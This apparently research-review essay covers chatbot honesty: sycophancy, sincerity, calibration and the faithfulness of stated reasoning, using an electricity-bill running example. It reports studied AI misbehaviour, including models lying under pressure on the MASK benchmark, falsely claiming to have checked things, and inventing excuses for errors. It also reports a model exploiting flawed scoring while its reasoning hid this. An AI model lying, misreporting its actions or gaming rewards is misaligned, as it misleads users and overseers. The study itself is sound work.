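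So at least some measures against sycophancy cause stubbornness. The evidence covers instructions and direct changes to a model's internal workings. Shapira and colleagues think more targeted training might separate the two behaviours. Such training would need to reward accepting good corrections as well as refusing bad ones.

Tests also need to cover both. *BASIL* (2025) compares how models update their beliefs with Bayes' rule and finds that sycophancy can make a model that updates too little look more rational. Suppose that after the meter reading a chatbot raises the fridge theory only from 10% to 50%, and the user's insistence then pushes it to 80%. The chatbot is now closer to the correct 91%, but only because she insisted, and it would have moved just as readily if she had been wrong.

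*Pander Score* (2026) offers a measure that can also detect reflexive contradiction. It estimates how much a chatbot's expressed confidence in a claim changes with the user's. If the user's confidence rises from 10% to 90% and the chatbot's rises from 10% to 50%, the slope is 40/80, or 0.5. A negative slope means that the chatbot becomes more doubtful as the user becomes more confident. The right slope is slightly above zero when users are more likely to be confident about true claims, as in the fridge example.

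### Was the position ever held?

A chatbot draws its replies partly at random, so its first answer may have been one of several it could easily have given. If it abandons that answer under pressure, it may not be giving up a position.

Huang and Zhang asked each model about every story 21 times to see how consistent its verdicts were. On the ten stories where Claude Sonnet 5's own verdicts were most divided, a fairly confident contrary opinion raised the rate at which it changed its verdict by 92 points, compared with 25.5 points over all the stories. The researchers also inserted verdicts that a model had reached in only a minority of its attempts. Under pressure, most models then went back to their usual verdict, almost regardless of what the user said. Huang and Zhang interpret this mostly as the models returning to their usual answers rather than deferring to the user.

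That explanation doesn't cover every case. On stories where Sonnet 5 had given the same verdict all 21 times, the contrary opinion still made it change its verdict 17.5 points more often. If holding a position means giving the same answer whenever someone asks, the model held these positions and sometimes dropped them for no good reason.

The model might instead have kept its original answer and only told the user what she wanted to hear. To test this, Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see their answer or that only an independent grader would. They told the models in both conditions that their score depended only on being correct. A model that was humouring the user should have given the grader its original answer, but the user's false claim shifted the models' answers by about the same amount in both conditions.

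This is evidence against flattery aimed at a particular listener, but not against the explanation from training. A model that learned to agree because raters approved may keep agreeing even when there is no approval to gain. The test also uses only the model's answers, so it can't show whether the model still internally represented the original answer as true.

A chatbot also has to keep its position consistent with its reasons. If it says "You're right, it's the fridge" but still maintains that the fridge used only 36 of the extra 200 kWh, it has changed its conclusion and kept the calculation that contradicts it. To give way properly, it would have to say which figure was wrong.

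## Sincerity: saying what it takes to be true

Sincerity means saying only what one takes to be true. When a chatbot gives in to a user and says "You're right, it's the fridge", it may have changed its view of the cause. But if it still takes the water heater to be the cause and is only saying what the user wants to hear, it is being insincere.

The philosopher Bernard Williams divided truthfulness into accuracy (taking care to form true beliefs) and sincerity (being disposed to say what one believes). People can have one without the other. A gullible friend may sincerely pass on a false rumour, and a good fraudster has to know the facts in order to misrepresent them.

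The same can happen with a chatbot. Suppose the electricity supplier's chatbot tells the user that the night tariff would lower her bill.

| What the chatbot takes to be true | What is true | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The night tariff would save her money. | It would. | Nothing. |
| The night tariff would save her money. | It wouldn't. | Accuracy. The chatbot sincerely tells her something false. |
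| The night tariff wouldn't save her money. | It wouldn't. | Sincerity. The chatbot has the facts right and tells her the opposite. |
| The night tariff wouldn't save her money. | It would. | Both, although what it tells her happens to be true. |

She can't find out whether the chatbot was sincere just by checking whether its advice was true.

A chatbot can also mislead her without saying anything false, as the supplier's chatbot does when it leaves out competitors' cheaper offers. Or it may recommend the night tariff only because a recommendation fits the conversation, without regard to whether the tariff would save her money. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this indifference to truth "bullshit".

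### Is there anything for a chatbot to be sincere about?

A chatbot can be sincere or insincere only if it takes some things to be true. In 2021, Owain Evans and others proposed judging AI systems by the truth of their statements alone, which avoids crediting them with beliefs. Miehling and colleagues disagree, because later research suggests that language models have internal states that work somewhat like beliefs. But those states are hard to read, as *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, a paper Miehling and colleagues cite, suggests.

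Researchers can also study only what the model says. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when nobody is pressuring it to deceive, provided its answers to related questions are consistent. For example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France should say so when asked, and should give directions to Paris when a traveller asks the way to the French capital.

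This definition can be tested, but it would miss a model that gives the same false answer everywhere. If training had taught a chatbot always to say that its supplier's tariffs are the cheapest, the test would classify that claim as a sincere mistake, even if the model internally represented the opposite.

The definition also allows a model to have beliefs on some questions and none on others. If a chatbot gives a different cause for the higher bill each time someone asks, it has no belief about the cause to be sincere about. It could still be sincere about the price per kilowatt-hour.

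### Putting models under pressure

MASK tests whether a model still says what it takes to be true when it has a reason to say something else. Ren and colleagues collected 1,500 examples, each about a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. They first asked each model about the fact directly three times, and added two related questions if the answer was yes or no. Then they gave the model a task that created an incentive to state something false, such as writing a press statement.

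Another language model classified each answer by the position it took, if any. "Some people say" did not count as a position. If the tested model's statement under pressure contradicted its earlier answers, the researchers counted it as a lie. They counted evasive replies and cases without a stable belief separately. Their hand labels for 150 examples matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time.

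Grok 2 lied in 63% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%, the lowest of the ten rates listed. No model in the main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46% of the examples, yet the most capable models generally had accurate beliefs in over 70% of cases.

Ren and colleagues also compared 27 models by the amount of computing used to train them. Those trained with more computing were usually more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). The models also differed in how their developers trained them to respond to users, so this doesn't show that extra computing causes dishonesty. But it does support Williams's distinction between accuracy and sincerity.

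It is less clear that all of these statements were lies. Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that the speaker intends the receiver to believe, among other conditions. They designed the examples so that the false text could plausibly deceive someone, but did not check separately whether the chatbot intended it to. In some examples, the person who would be deceived isn't the user. If a user asks for a false press statement and gets one, the chatbot has helped her deceive the public, but it hasn't deceived her. A ghostwriter who did the same would be doing something wrong, but not lying to the client.

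Other examples are closer to the case of the supplier's chatbot. According to Scale Labs' *MASK* page, hidden instructions in 27% of the 500 private examples give the model a fact and encourage it to tell the user something else. In another 12%, someone asks the model to produce disinformation. A model's overall score combines these situations, so it doesn't show how often the model would lie to a user who wants to understand her bill.

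The same page lists the percentage of private examples in which later models did not lie. Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning scored 95%, compared with 72% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning and 60% for GPT-4o. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose to 82% with reasoning, but o3-mini did no better with more of it, scoring 50% at its lowest reasoning setting and 47% at its highest, a difference within the margin of error.

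These scores make models look more forthright than they are, because evasion counts as not lying. According to Scale Labs, models evaded the question or had no clear belief in roughly 25% to 35% of cases. If this range applies to Claude Sonnet 4, it said what it took to be true in only about 60% to 70% of the examples. The people who wrote the examples tested them on seven older models. Newer models may resist these particular pressures and still give in to others.

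*The MASK Benchmark* doesn't count misleading omissions as lies either. In an online discussion, a member of the team acknowledged that they count as evasion, although they can manipulate what the user believes. The supplier's chatbot could therefore leave out the competitor's tariff without the test counting this as a lie.

### "It's the heater, but I don't believe it is"

MASK doesn't show whether models understand that someone who asserts a claim presents herself as believing it. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed in 1942 that sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sound absurd even though they could be true, since it can rain without the speaker believing it. Philosophers call this puzzle Moore's paradox. The usual explanation is that the speaker presents herself as believing that it is raining and then denies that she believes it.

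Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested how 11 open language models of various sizes and Claude Haiku 5.5 handle such sentences. The researchers selected 200 simple claims, such as "The side gate is closed", from candidates generated by a language model, and gave each one three endings. "But I don't believe that" made it a Moorean sentence, "but it isn't" made it a contradiction, and "but that's okay" made it an ordinary remark. They asked the models to imagine that a woman called Robin had sincerely said one of these sentences and to judge whether it made sense.

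Overall, the models accepted the ordinary remarks most often, then the Moorean sentences, then the contradictions, as people do in a similar task. Rewording the Moorean sentences generally did not make the models accept them more often, so the models weren't just recognising a fixed string of words.

The researchers then changed the situation so that a teacher asks Robin to read out "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and add her own comment. Robin says she doesn't believe it. There is no paradox, because she is reading the sentence and not asserting it. The models accepted the Moorean sentence 53 percentage points more often here when they reasoned before answering, and 40 points more often when they didn't. Acceptance of the ordinary remarks rose by only 6 and 15 points, respectively. The models therefore distinguished asserting a sentence from reading it aloud.

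Zheng and colleagues also asked whether the models reach these judgments by thinking about the speaker. In the framework they used, a listener who hears some words works out the speaker's situation by asking when she would have said them:

P(situation | words) ∝ P(situation) × P(words | situation)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". If the speaker would never use those words in a given situation, the last factor is zero and the listener should rule that situation out. The researchers described 12 situations and asked each model how likely Robin was to say various things in each one. Separately, they told the model what Robin had said and asked how likely each situation was.

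In one situation, inspection results show that a glass skywalk is safe, but Robin can't shake the feeling that it will give way. If people should assert only what they believe, she should say that the skywalk isn't safe. If they should assert what their evidence supports, she could sensibly say the Moorean sentence "It's safe, but I don't believe it is." Most of the models' answers had Robin follow her belief and ruled out the Moorean sentence. Yet given that she had said it, many of the same models classed this situation as a possible explanation. With reasoning on, the four model families accepted as explanations 27% to 58% of the situations that their own answers about the speaker had ruled out, compared with 2% to 34% without reasoning.

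When the models saw the Moorean sentence without context, they invoked a rule about assertion and then rejected the sentence in 70% of their written reasoning texts. Claude Haiku and the Qwen models usually mentioned Moore by name. Claude Haiku invoked the rule in every text about the skywalk and rejected Robin's remark in about half of them, although the situation was meant to make it acceptable. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and don't treat it as a requirement on speakers. They acknowledge that written reasoning may not show how a model reached its judgment, and that larger commercial models may behave differently.

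All of these tests asked about Robin, so they don't show whether the models themselves are sincere. Someone can understand that assertion requires belief and still lie. In fact, a liar relies on listeners to assume that he believes what he says.

The skywalk example also suggests that a rule to assert only what the evidence supports would be more useful for chatbots than a rule to assert only what they believe. If chatbots have no beliefs, the rule about belief gives them no guidance, but they can still follow the one about evidence. For example, a chatbot shouldn't tell the user that her thermostat has failed if its only evidence is that her bill went up.

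### The charge of indifference

Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued in 2024 that ChatGPT produces bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to hide it, a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, traces this indifference to training on human ratings.

In DeVilling's example, a user asks when her package will arrive, and a model without access to the delivery records tells her to expect it within three to five business days. In an exchange from October 2024, another model gave the exact time in Tokyo and admitted only when the user questioned it that it had no clock. DeVilling argues that raters prefer fluent, confident and complete answers, so training teaches models to sound as if they know. The result is "a reward landscape where truth carries no gradient", meaning that training does not reward a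 model for being right.

The evidence for this mechanism is mostly indirect. DeVilling presents the paper as a conceptual argument and its examples as illustrations. The paper cites a 2023 study in which evaluators preferred a chatbot's answers to patients' questions over physicians' answers. They rated the answers for quality and empathy, but nobody assessed accuracy separately. This shows that people can prefer an answer without checking whether it is true, although the preferred answers may have been accurate.

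The claim that truth carries no gradient is also too strong, because raters do catch some errors. Suppose a confident answer scores 0 if the rater catches a mistake and 1 otherwise, while "I don't know" scores 0.5. If a model's guesses are right 30% of the time and raters catch 20% of its mistakes, guessing scores an average of 1 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.86, well above the 0.5 for admitting ignorance. If raters caught every mistake, guessing would average only 0.3. In this example, admitting ignorance scores higher once raters catch more than about 71% of mistakes. Such training rewards truth as far as raters can recognise it, so the problem is worst with claims they can't easily check.

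Training on problems whose answers a program can check weakens the charge of indifference, since it rewards answers for being right and not just for seeming right. DeVilling limits the argument to training on human ratings, but adds that newer methods don't explicitly reward a model for admitting ignorance either. If a correct answer earns a point and "I don't know" earns nothing, even a poor guess raises the expected score. A program also can't check a model's answer about when a package will arrive if the model has no delivery records.

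The MASK results don't settle whether models lie or bullshit. A model that contradicts its own earlier answer might be hiding what it takes to be true, or it might be producing whatever the task calls for without regard to the truth. Changing the facts would help to separate the two. If the supplier's chatbot recommended the night tariff in the same words whether or not the tariff would save the user money, that would suggest indifference. If it changed its story when the tariff was a bad deal, for example by inventing a discount to cover the difference, it would be using its knowledge of the truth to deceive her. She would get bad advice either way, but an indifferent chatbot needs to start taking account of the facts, while a lying one already does and needs to report them.

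### What honesty requires in different conversations

Honesty doesn't require every sentence a chatbot produces to be literally true. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022), in *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish five kinds of utterance and argue that different standards apply to each:

- Assertives describe the world and should be true.
- Directives, such as advice, should serve an end the listener has reason to pursue, by means that work.
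- Expressives, such as thanks or apologies, express the speaker's state of mind.
- Performatives, such as a declaration of war, change something only if the speaker has the authority.
- Commissives, such as promises, succeed if the speaker keeps them.

"Switch to the night tariff" is bad advice if switching would help the supplier but cost the user money, even though an instruction can't be false.

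Standards also vary with the purpose of the conversation. In a journal article, scientists should support their claims with evidence, but in an informal discussion they may share an untested hunch. A textbook can simplify what a research paper has to state exactly. In public debate, people also need to be civil. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that how much evidence a claim needs depends partly on the consequences of being wrong. If the user only wants ideas about her bill, the chatbot can suggest the thermostat straight away. It needs better evidence before it tells her that the thermostat is broken and that she should pay a plumber €90.

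The chatbot must still be sincere. It can offer a hunch in one conversation and report a finding in another, but it shouldn't present a hunch as a finding in either.

Developers also write honesty standards for their models, as Anthropic does in its constitution and OpenAI in its Model Spec. Such standards have to deal with white lies, withheld information and role-play.

Miehling and colleagues describe how people rating Google's LaMDA often marked it down for answering "I don't know" when asked about its favourite island. An invented favourite would have been harmless small talk, but false, and rewarding polite white lies like this teaches the model to say false things because people like them. The maxims that Miehling and colleagues propose for chatbots require both politeness and honesty, which rarely conflict when a chatbot helps with a problem. If the user has written a weak letter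 of complaint, the chatbot can praise the clear opening and point out that she forgot to include the meter readings, without calling the letter excellent.

A chatbot can sometimes legitimately withhold information, such as how to make fireworks at home or another customer's data. Miehling and colleagues propose a maxim of transparency, which requires a chatbot to be open about what it is unwilling to discuss. The supplier's chatbot would meet this requirement by disclosing its restriction. It should also avoid calling the night tariff "your best option", because the user will probably think the comparison includes other suppliers.

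In role-play, false sentences aren't lies as long as both parties know they are pretending. Ren and colleagues excluded obvious role-play and fiction from MASK for a related reason. If the user asks the chatbot to play a call-centre worker so she can practise her complaint, it can say "We have already checked your meter" without lying. But if she stops and asks whether suppliers really have to recheck a meter on request, she needs a truthful answer. If it's unclear whether she is still role-playing, the chatbot should ask or make clear which part is fiction.

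### "I checked your tariff"

A chatbot's claims about itself are sometimes easier to verify than its claims about the world. If it says "I checked your tariff", it should have looked the tariff up. When a chatbot uses a search tool, the surrounding software records the request and its result. Without such a record, and if the user never supplied the tariff, the claim is false, and establishing this doesn't require knowing whether the chatbot has beliefs.

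Falsely claiming to have checked a price can do more damage than giving a wrong one, because it gives the user a reason not to check it herself. She may look at her bill if the chatbot says the price is "probably €0.30", but she has less reason to if it says it has just looked the price up. The chatbot could truthfully say, "I haven't looked up your tariff. I'm using the €0.30 you gave me."

Miehling and colleagues give another example of a chatbot falsely reporting an action. Someone asks about negotiations at a climate summit, and the assistant says that it is gathering the latest news and will attend the next briefing. Their maxim requires a chatbot to be clear about what it can and can't do, which depends on the technology. "I'll look that up" is misleading from a chatbot without search but may be true from one with it, and "I'll remind you on Friday" is a promise only if the software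 can send a reminder.

A chatbot may also invent an explanation when someone catches it in an error. *Speaking to No One* (Brosnahan and Lipińska, 2026) includes an exchange in which a user asks a model to calculate a SHA-256 hash, a long code that a fixed procedure derives from the input. The model gets it wrong and first says that it probably mixed up the result with another hash in its "cache". When the user asks what this means, it says that it was lazy and overconfident and had chosen a "fast mode".

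Brosnahan and Lipińska call this account false because the processes and motives it describes don't exist. They seem right about the laziness, and the model gave no evidence of a cache. But the account also included the claim that the model had relied on a pattern instead of calculating step by step, which may be roughly correct if it produced the code without a tool. The user had no way to separate this plausible technical description from the invented motives. The right answer was just that the model had not run the hash function.

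### Who is "I"?

Brosnahan and Lipińska are mainly concerned with the word "I". Others have proposed banning chatbots from making emotional statements such as "I care" or "I am sad". Brosnahan and Lipińska think this wouldn't go far enough, because "I think" and "in my opinion" also suggest that someone is there to think or have an opinion. They call the conflict between the appearance of a subject and the absence of one "ontological dissonance".

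They don't think a disclaimer solves the problem. In one of their examples, a user tells a chatbot that it understands her better than anyone. It replies that it doesn't understand things as people do. She suggests that it may be limited in what it can say, and it answers that it is designed to follow certain guidelines. "That sounds like you're restricted," she says. The chatbot's statements may all be true, but together they encourage her to imagine a hidden person who isn't free to speak. To avoid misleading her, the chatbot would have to say directly that its guidelines aren't evidence of someone behind the replies.

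Brosnahan and Lipińska worry mostly about rare cases in which long conversations contribute to delusions. They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but that estimate doesn't separate distress caused by the chatbot from distress that began earlier. Their argument is philosophical, and they report no experiment comparing chatbots that use the first person with chatbots that don't. They also assume that chatbots have no subjective experience. Someone who is unsure about this could still object to a chatbot saying "I care", because nobody has good evidence that it is true.

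Developers have some reason to keep certain first-person forms. In ordinary English, "I think it's the heater" is often a weaker way of saying that it's the heater, rather than a report about the speaker's mind. If developers removed "I think" without replacing it, the chatbot would sound more certain than its evidence allows. "I" can also show where a claim comes from. "I calculated 200 kWh" and "your supplier reports 200 kWh" call for different checks, and "I was wrong about the price" shows who made the mistake. Users don't have to be confused by the word either, since on Mallory's account they can treat the speaker as a character in a fiction and still learn from what it says.

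This case is strongest for phrases that help the user decide what to check, though even these have substitutes. "The heater is the most likely cause" is as clear as "I think it's the heater" and doesn't suggest that the chatbot thinks. Rewording every sentence this way would make the conversation stiff, and there is little evidence that it would prevent misunderstandings.

"I care about getting your bill down" is harder to defend. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are wary of such expressive statements because they seem to presuppose that the speaker has the state of mind expressed. The sentence also doesn't help the user find out why her bill went up, and it may make her less likely to check the chatbot's advice. The chatbot could instead ask for the dates and kilowatt-hours on both bills, which would help her whether or not the chatbot cares.

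## Saying how sure it is and how it got there

A chatbot can sincerely tell the user that the water heater is the most likely cause and still not tell her enough to act on. Checking the heater's timer takes a minute, so she should do that even if the heater is unlikely to be the cause. But suppose calling a plumber leaves her €30 better off if the visit finds a fault and €90 worse off if it doesn't. If *p* is the probability of a fault, she gains on average only if 30*p* is more than 90(1 − *p*), so *p* has to be above 75%. If the chatbot says only "It's the heater", she doesn't know whether it would put the probability at 55% or 95%.

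She also needs to know why the chatbot thinks so. If it says that its diagnosis assumes the two bills cover the same number of days, she can correct it when she notices the 42 days. Knowing its reasons also helps her tell whether its opinion adds anything to hers. If the chatbot is 80% sure mainly because she mentioned that the heater is old, it is only repeating her suspicion, and she shouldn't count its opinion as a second piece of evidence.

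### Measuring confidence

A chatbot is calibrated if its claims prove true as often as its stated confidence implies. If it makes 100 claims with 90% confidence and 70 of them prove true, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. To get one figure, researchers sort the claims into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of true claims in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of claims in its band. This average is the expected calibration error.

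A chatbot that gets 70% of its diagnoses right could say "70%" every time and be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would never help the user tell a right diagnosis from a wrong one. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, which is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Confidence assigned at random would score 50%.

The Brier score reflects both. For each answer, it takes the stated probability, subtracts 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. If 70% of a chatbot's claims are true, stating 90% for each gives an average of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, while stating the honest 70% gives 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, the lowest average possible with a single figure.

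ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used this score to compare 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some questions required calculation or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for facts that hardly anyone could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random and saying "25%" each time, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

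A Brier score also improves when a model gets more answers right, so these results don't measure calibration alone. Opus 4.6 tended to be underconfident on all four kinds of question. One volunteer is too few to show how well people in general would do.

Models that state the same confidence can differ in how often they are right. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave models a quiz on reading charts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84%. Anthropic's Fable 5 was also right 97% of the time, but its average confidence was 89%. The quiz had 34 underlying questions, each in three variants, so small differences mean little.

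Even a model that is often wrong can give useful warnings about its answers. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 got only 41% right on a test that involved filling gaps in proofs, but had an average calibration error of 13 points, one of the three lowest. When GPT-5.2 stated the highest level of confidence, its calibration error was less than one point, so on that task its near-certain answers were right about as often as it claimed.

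Models do much worse at predicting whether they can solve open research problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unproved conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that by its own estimate it had at least a 50% chance of settling. They removed 13 that were already solved or had faulty statements. The model then worked on the rest with research tools and several copies of itself.

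| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 (38%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The model's stated chances averaged 62%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it found nine. Its ranking was more useful, since a solved problem had a higher stated chance than an unsolved one about 71% of the time. A mathematician with time for only a few of these problems would do well to start with those the model rated highest, but shouldn't expect to solve most of them.

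The way the researchers chose the problems probably made the overconfidence look worse. The study has results only for problems that the model gave at least a 50% chance of solving, and these will include many whose difficulty it underestimated. Predicting the outcome of weeks of work is also harder than judging an answer already on the page.

### Why guessing pays

Part of the explanation for overconfidence may lie in how developers test models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students who guess in exams. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability *p* of being right, the expected scores are

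guess: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

"I don't know": 0

Guessing therefore scores higher on average than admitting ignorance whenever *p* is above zero. This holds even for a random guess at a stranger's birthday, which has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, it gave three different wrong dates, even though they had told it to answer only if it knew.

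"Why Language Models Hallucinate" found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave some. On such tests, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. Asking for clarification earns nothing either, so a chatbot that asked which period each bill covered would get the same mark as one that wrongly blamed the fridge.

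Kalai and colleagues propose to subtract points for mistakes and to state the penalty in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a mistake costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A right answer would still earn 1 and "I don't know" 0. The expected score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Multiplying by 1 − *t* shows that this is positive when *p*(1 − *t*) is greater than (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. Answering therefore raises the model's expected score only when its confidence is above the stated threshold. A mistake loses 1 point at *t* = 0.5, 3 points at 0.75, and 9 points at 0.9. (The paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.) The user's decision about the plumber corresponds to *t* = 0.75, since a useless visit costs her three times what a useful one saves.

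Testers could vary *t* and check whether a model declines to answer more often as the penalty for mistakes rises. A model could pass this test without stating a percentage, by giving the most useful answer in which it has enough confidence. For example, its confidence might be too low to name the heater but high enough to say that the fridge can't explain the whole increase.

The derivation shows what a model that maximises its score should do, but only training models under different scoring rules could show how much of today's overconfidence comes from these tests. Kalai and colleagues also argue that a model will make some errors before anyone tests it. If 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, they expect it to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training, because it can't work out a birthday from a person's name. Better scoring wouldn't supply the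 missing birthdays, but it would make "I don't know" score better than a guess.

### From the model to the user

A model's internal activity may indicate its reliability better than its stated confidence does. For *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers recorded a model's internal activity as it answered questions that didn't mention confidence. A simple statistical model could predict from this activity how often the language model would get each question right over repeated attempts. But the pattern that predicted accuracy was almost unrelated to the one that determined the language model's stated confidence. Adjusting the internal activity made the stated confidence better calibrated.

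More information is lost between the chatbot's answer and the user's impression of it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a model's answers to questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They took the model's own confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, which the participants couldn't see. These probabilities were higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 75% to 78% of the time. The same was true of the participants' estimates only 59% to 60% of the time, which is not much better than chance.

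Steyvers and colleagues then varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", so they did understand expressions of doubt. They were also more confident after reading longer explanations, although the extra text made them no better at spotting wrong answers.

The researchers also worked out what would have happened if people had seen only explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. With those explanations, people's estimates of the model's accuracy were closer to the truth and better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. People also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and those answers didn't improve. Most people lacked the knowledge to find the right answer, even when they had reason to doubt the model's.

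The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old, and participants couldn't ask follow-up questions. But the finding about length is more about readers than models. Six paragraphs on thermostats may convince a user that the chatbot has diagnosed the fault, even if nothing in them helps distinguish a broken thermostat from a changed timer.

### No certificate, no verdict

Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, proposes a stricter rule for questions that affect public debate, legal status, health or liberty. An AI system may state or deny a claim on such questions only if it can produce a certificate, which is a record of its grounds that an auditor can check and the people affected can challenge. Otherwise it must answer "undetermined" and explain what is missing. Adding "probably" doesn't exempt an answer from the rule if people would still take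 it as a verdict.

Jülich adapts this idea from the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that one can assert that something exists only if one can construct it. In Jülich's example, citizens ask a chatbot whether a cabinet secretary was corrupt in awarding oil leases. The standard in use requires, among other things, a benefit worth at least $500,000 in exchange for favourable terms. Early records put the value between $300,000 and $800,000, so they don't show whether it reached the threshold. A committee later publishes evidence of the exchange, and new records put the value between $760,000 and $840,000. The other conditions are also established, so the chatbot may now say that the secretary's conduct meets the standard. A citizen can accept all this evidence and still ask who chose $500,000 as the threshold.

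The electricity example shows how the rule works, though the rule isn't meant for household bills. Suppose the two bills cover equal periods and show a rise of 200 kWh, and the "main cause" must account for more than 100 kWh. A certificate for blaming the heater would include both bills, the heater's power rating, a record of its running hours and the calculation, all of which the user could check. If the records show only that the 2 kW heater ran for 40 to 110 extra hours, it used 80 to 220 kWh more, and the answer is "undetermined". If a better record narrows this to 85 to 95 hours, the heater used 170 to 190 kWh more, and the chatbot may name it as the main cause.

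A chatbot also needs evidence to deny a claim. A lack of evidence that the fridge is the cause doesn't rule it out, but a plug-in meter reading of 30 to 45 kWh for the month does, because even 45 kWh is well below 100. The chatbot would need a test of the thermostat to say that it had failed, since a changed timer could produce the same running hours.

The rule would suppress many correct answers. Suppose nobody has recorded the heater's running hours in 100 cases like this one, and the heater is the main cause in 80 of them. The chatbot would have to answer "undetermined" every time, withholding 80 correct diagnoses to avoid 20 mistakes. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a mistake loses 3, naming the heater every time would score 80 − 60 = 20, which is better than the 0 points for abstaining. If a mistake loses 9, it would score 80 − 180 = −100, and abstaining would be better.

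Jülich accepts that the rule would reduce the number of definite answers and could make checking expensive. An answer of "undetermined" can also do harm. A benefits office may have to decide a claim by a legal deadline, and people whose records are incomplete may get that answer more often than others. But he doesn't think high accuracy can replace a certificate, because accuracy describes a whole class of answers and gives a citizen nothing to examine in the one they received.

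That argument is convincing for an accusation of corruption, which many people will hear and few will check. It is weaker in the plumber case, because the user bears the cost herself and can weigh it against the odds. A well-calibrated "80%", with the calculation and a warning that nobody has recorded the heater's hours, would help her more than "undetermined".

### Testing the stated reasons

A certificate supports a claim regardless of how the chatbot arrived at it. A chatbot's account of how it reached an answer is faithful only if it matches the process that produced the answer.

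Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning reports what influenced its answer by planting a hint. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added line such as "a professor thinks the answer is C". If the model chooses C much more often with the line, the hint influenced it, and the researchers check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. For example, if a model chooses C in 10 of 100 runs without the hint and 60 of 100 with it, the hint probably caused about 50 of those 60 choices. If the written reasoning mentions the hint in only 15 of the 60, then in about 35 or more it probably leaves out what decided the answer.

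Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran tests of this kind in 2025. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was generally longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. The researchers also trained a model on tasks whose scoring had a flaw it could exploit. It learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most of these set-ups its reasoning mentioned this in less than 2% of cases.

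Later in 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, repeated the hint test with clues that took several steps to work out. The models' reasoning then nearly always showed that they were using the clue. This makes sense because written steps help a model with a long calculation, but it doesn't need them to copy a professor's answer. The two findings suggest that written reasoning is more likely to reveal a hard calculation than a simple influence, such as a user's opinion or an instruction to favour one supplier. Both findings concern models from 2025, and newer ones may differ.

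### Can a model report on itself?

Asking the chatbot how it got an answer may not help. In research published in 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the sum, another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. But when asked how it had done this, the model described the method taught at school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. That method gives the right answer, but the model hadn't used it. Its training text contains many explanations of how people add and very little about how language models do.

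Lindsey's later study, which Fenoglio discusses, inserted concepts into models and shows that their self-reports aren't always just imitation. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and correctly named an inserted concept in about 20% of trials and rarely reported one when there was none.

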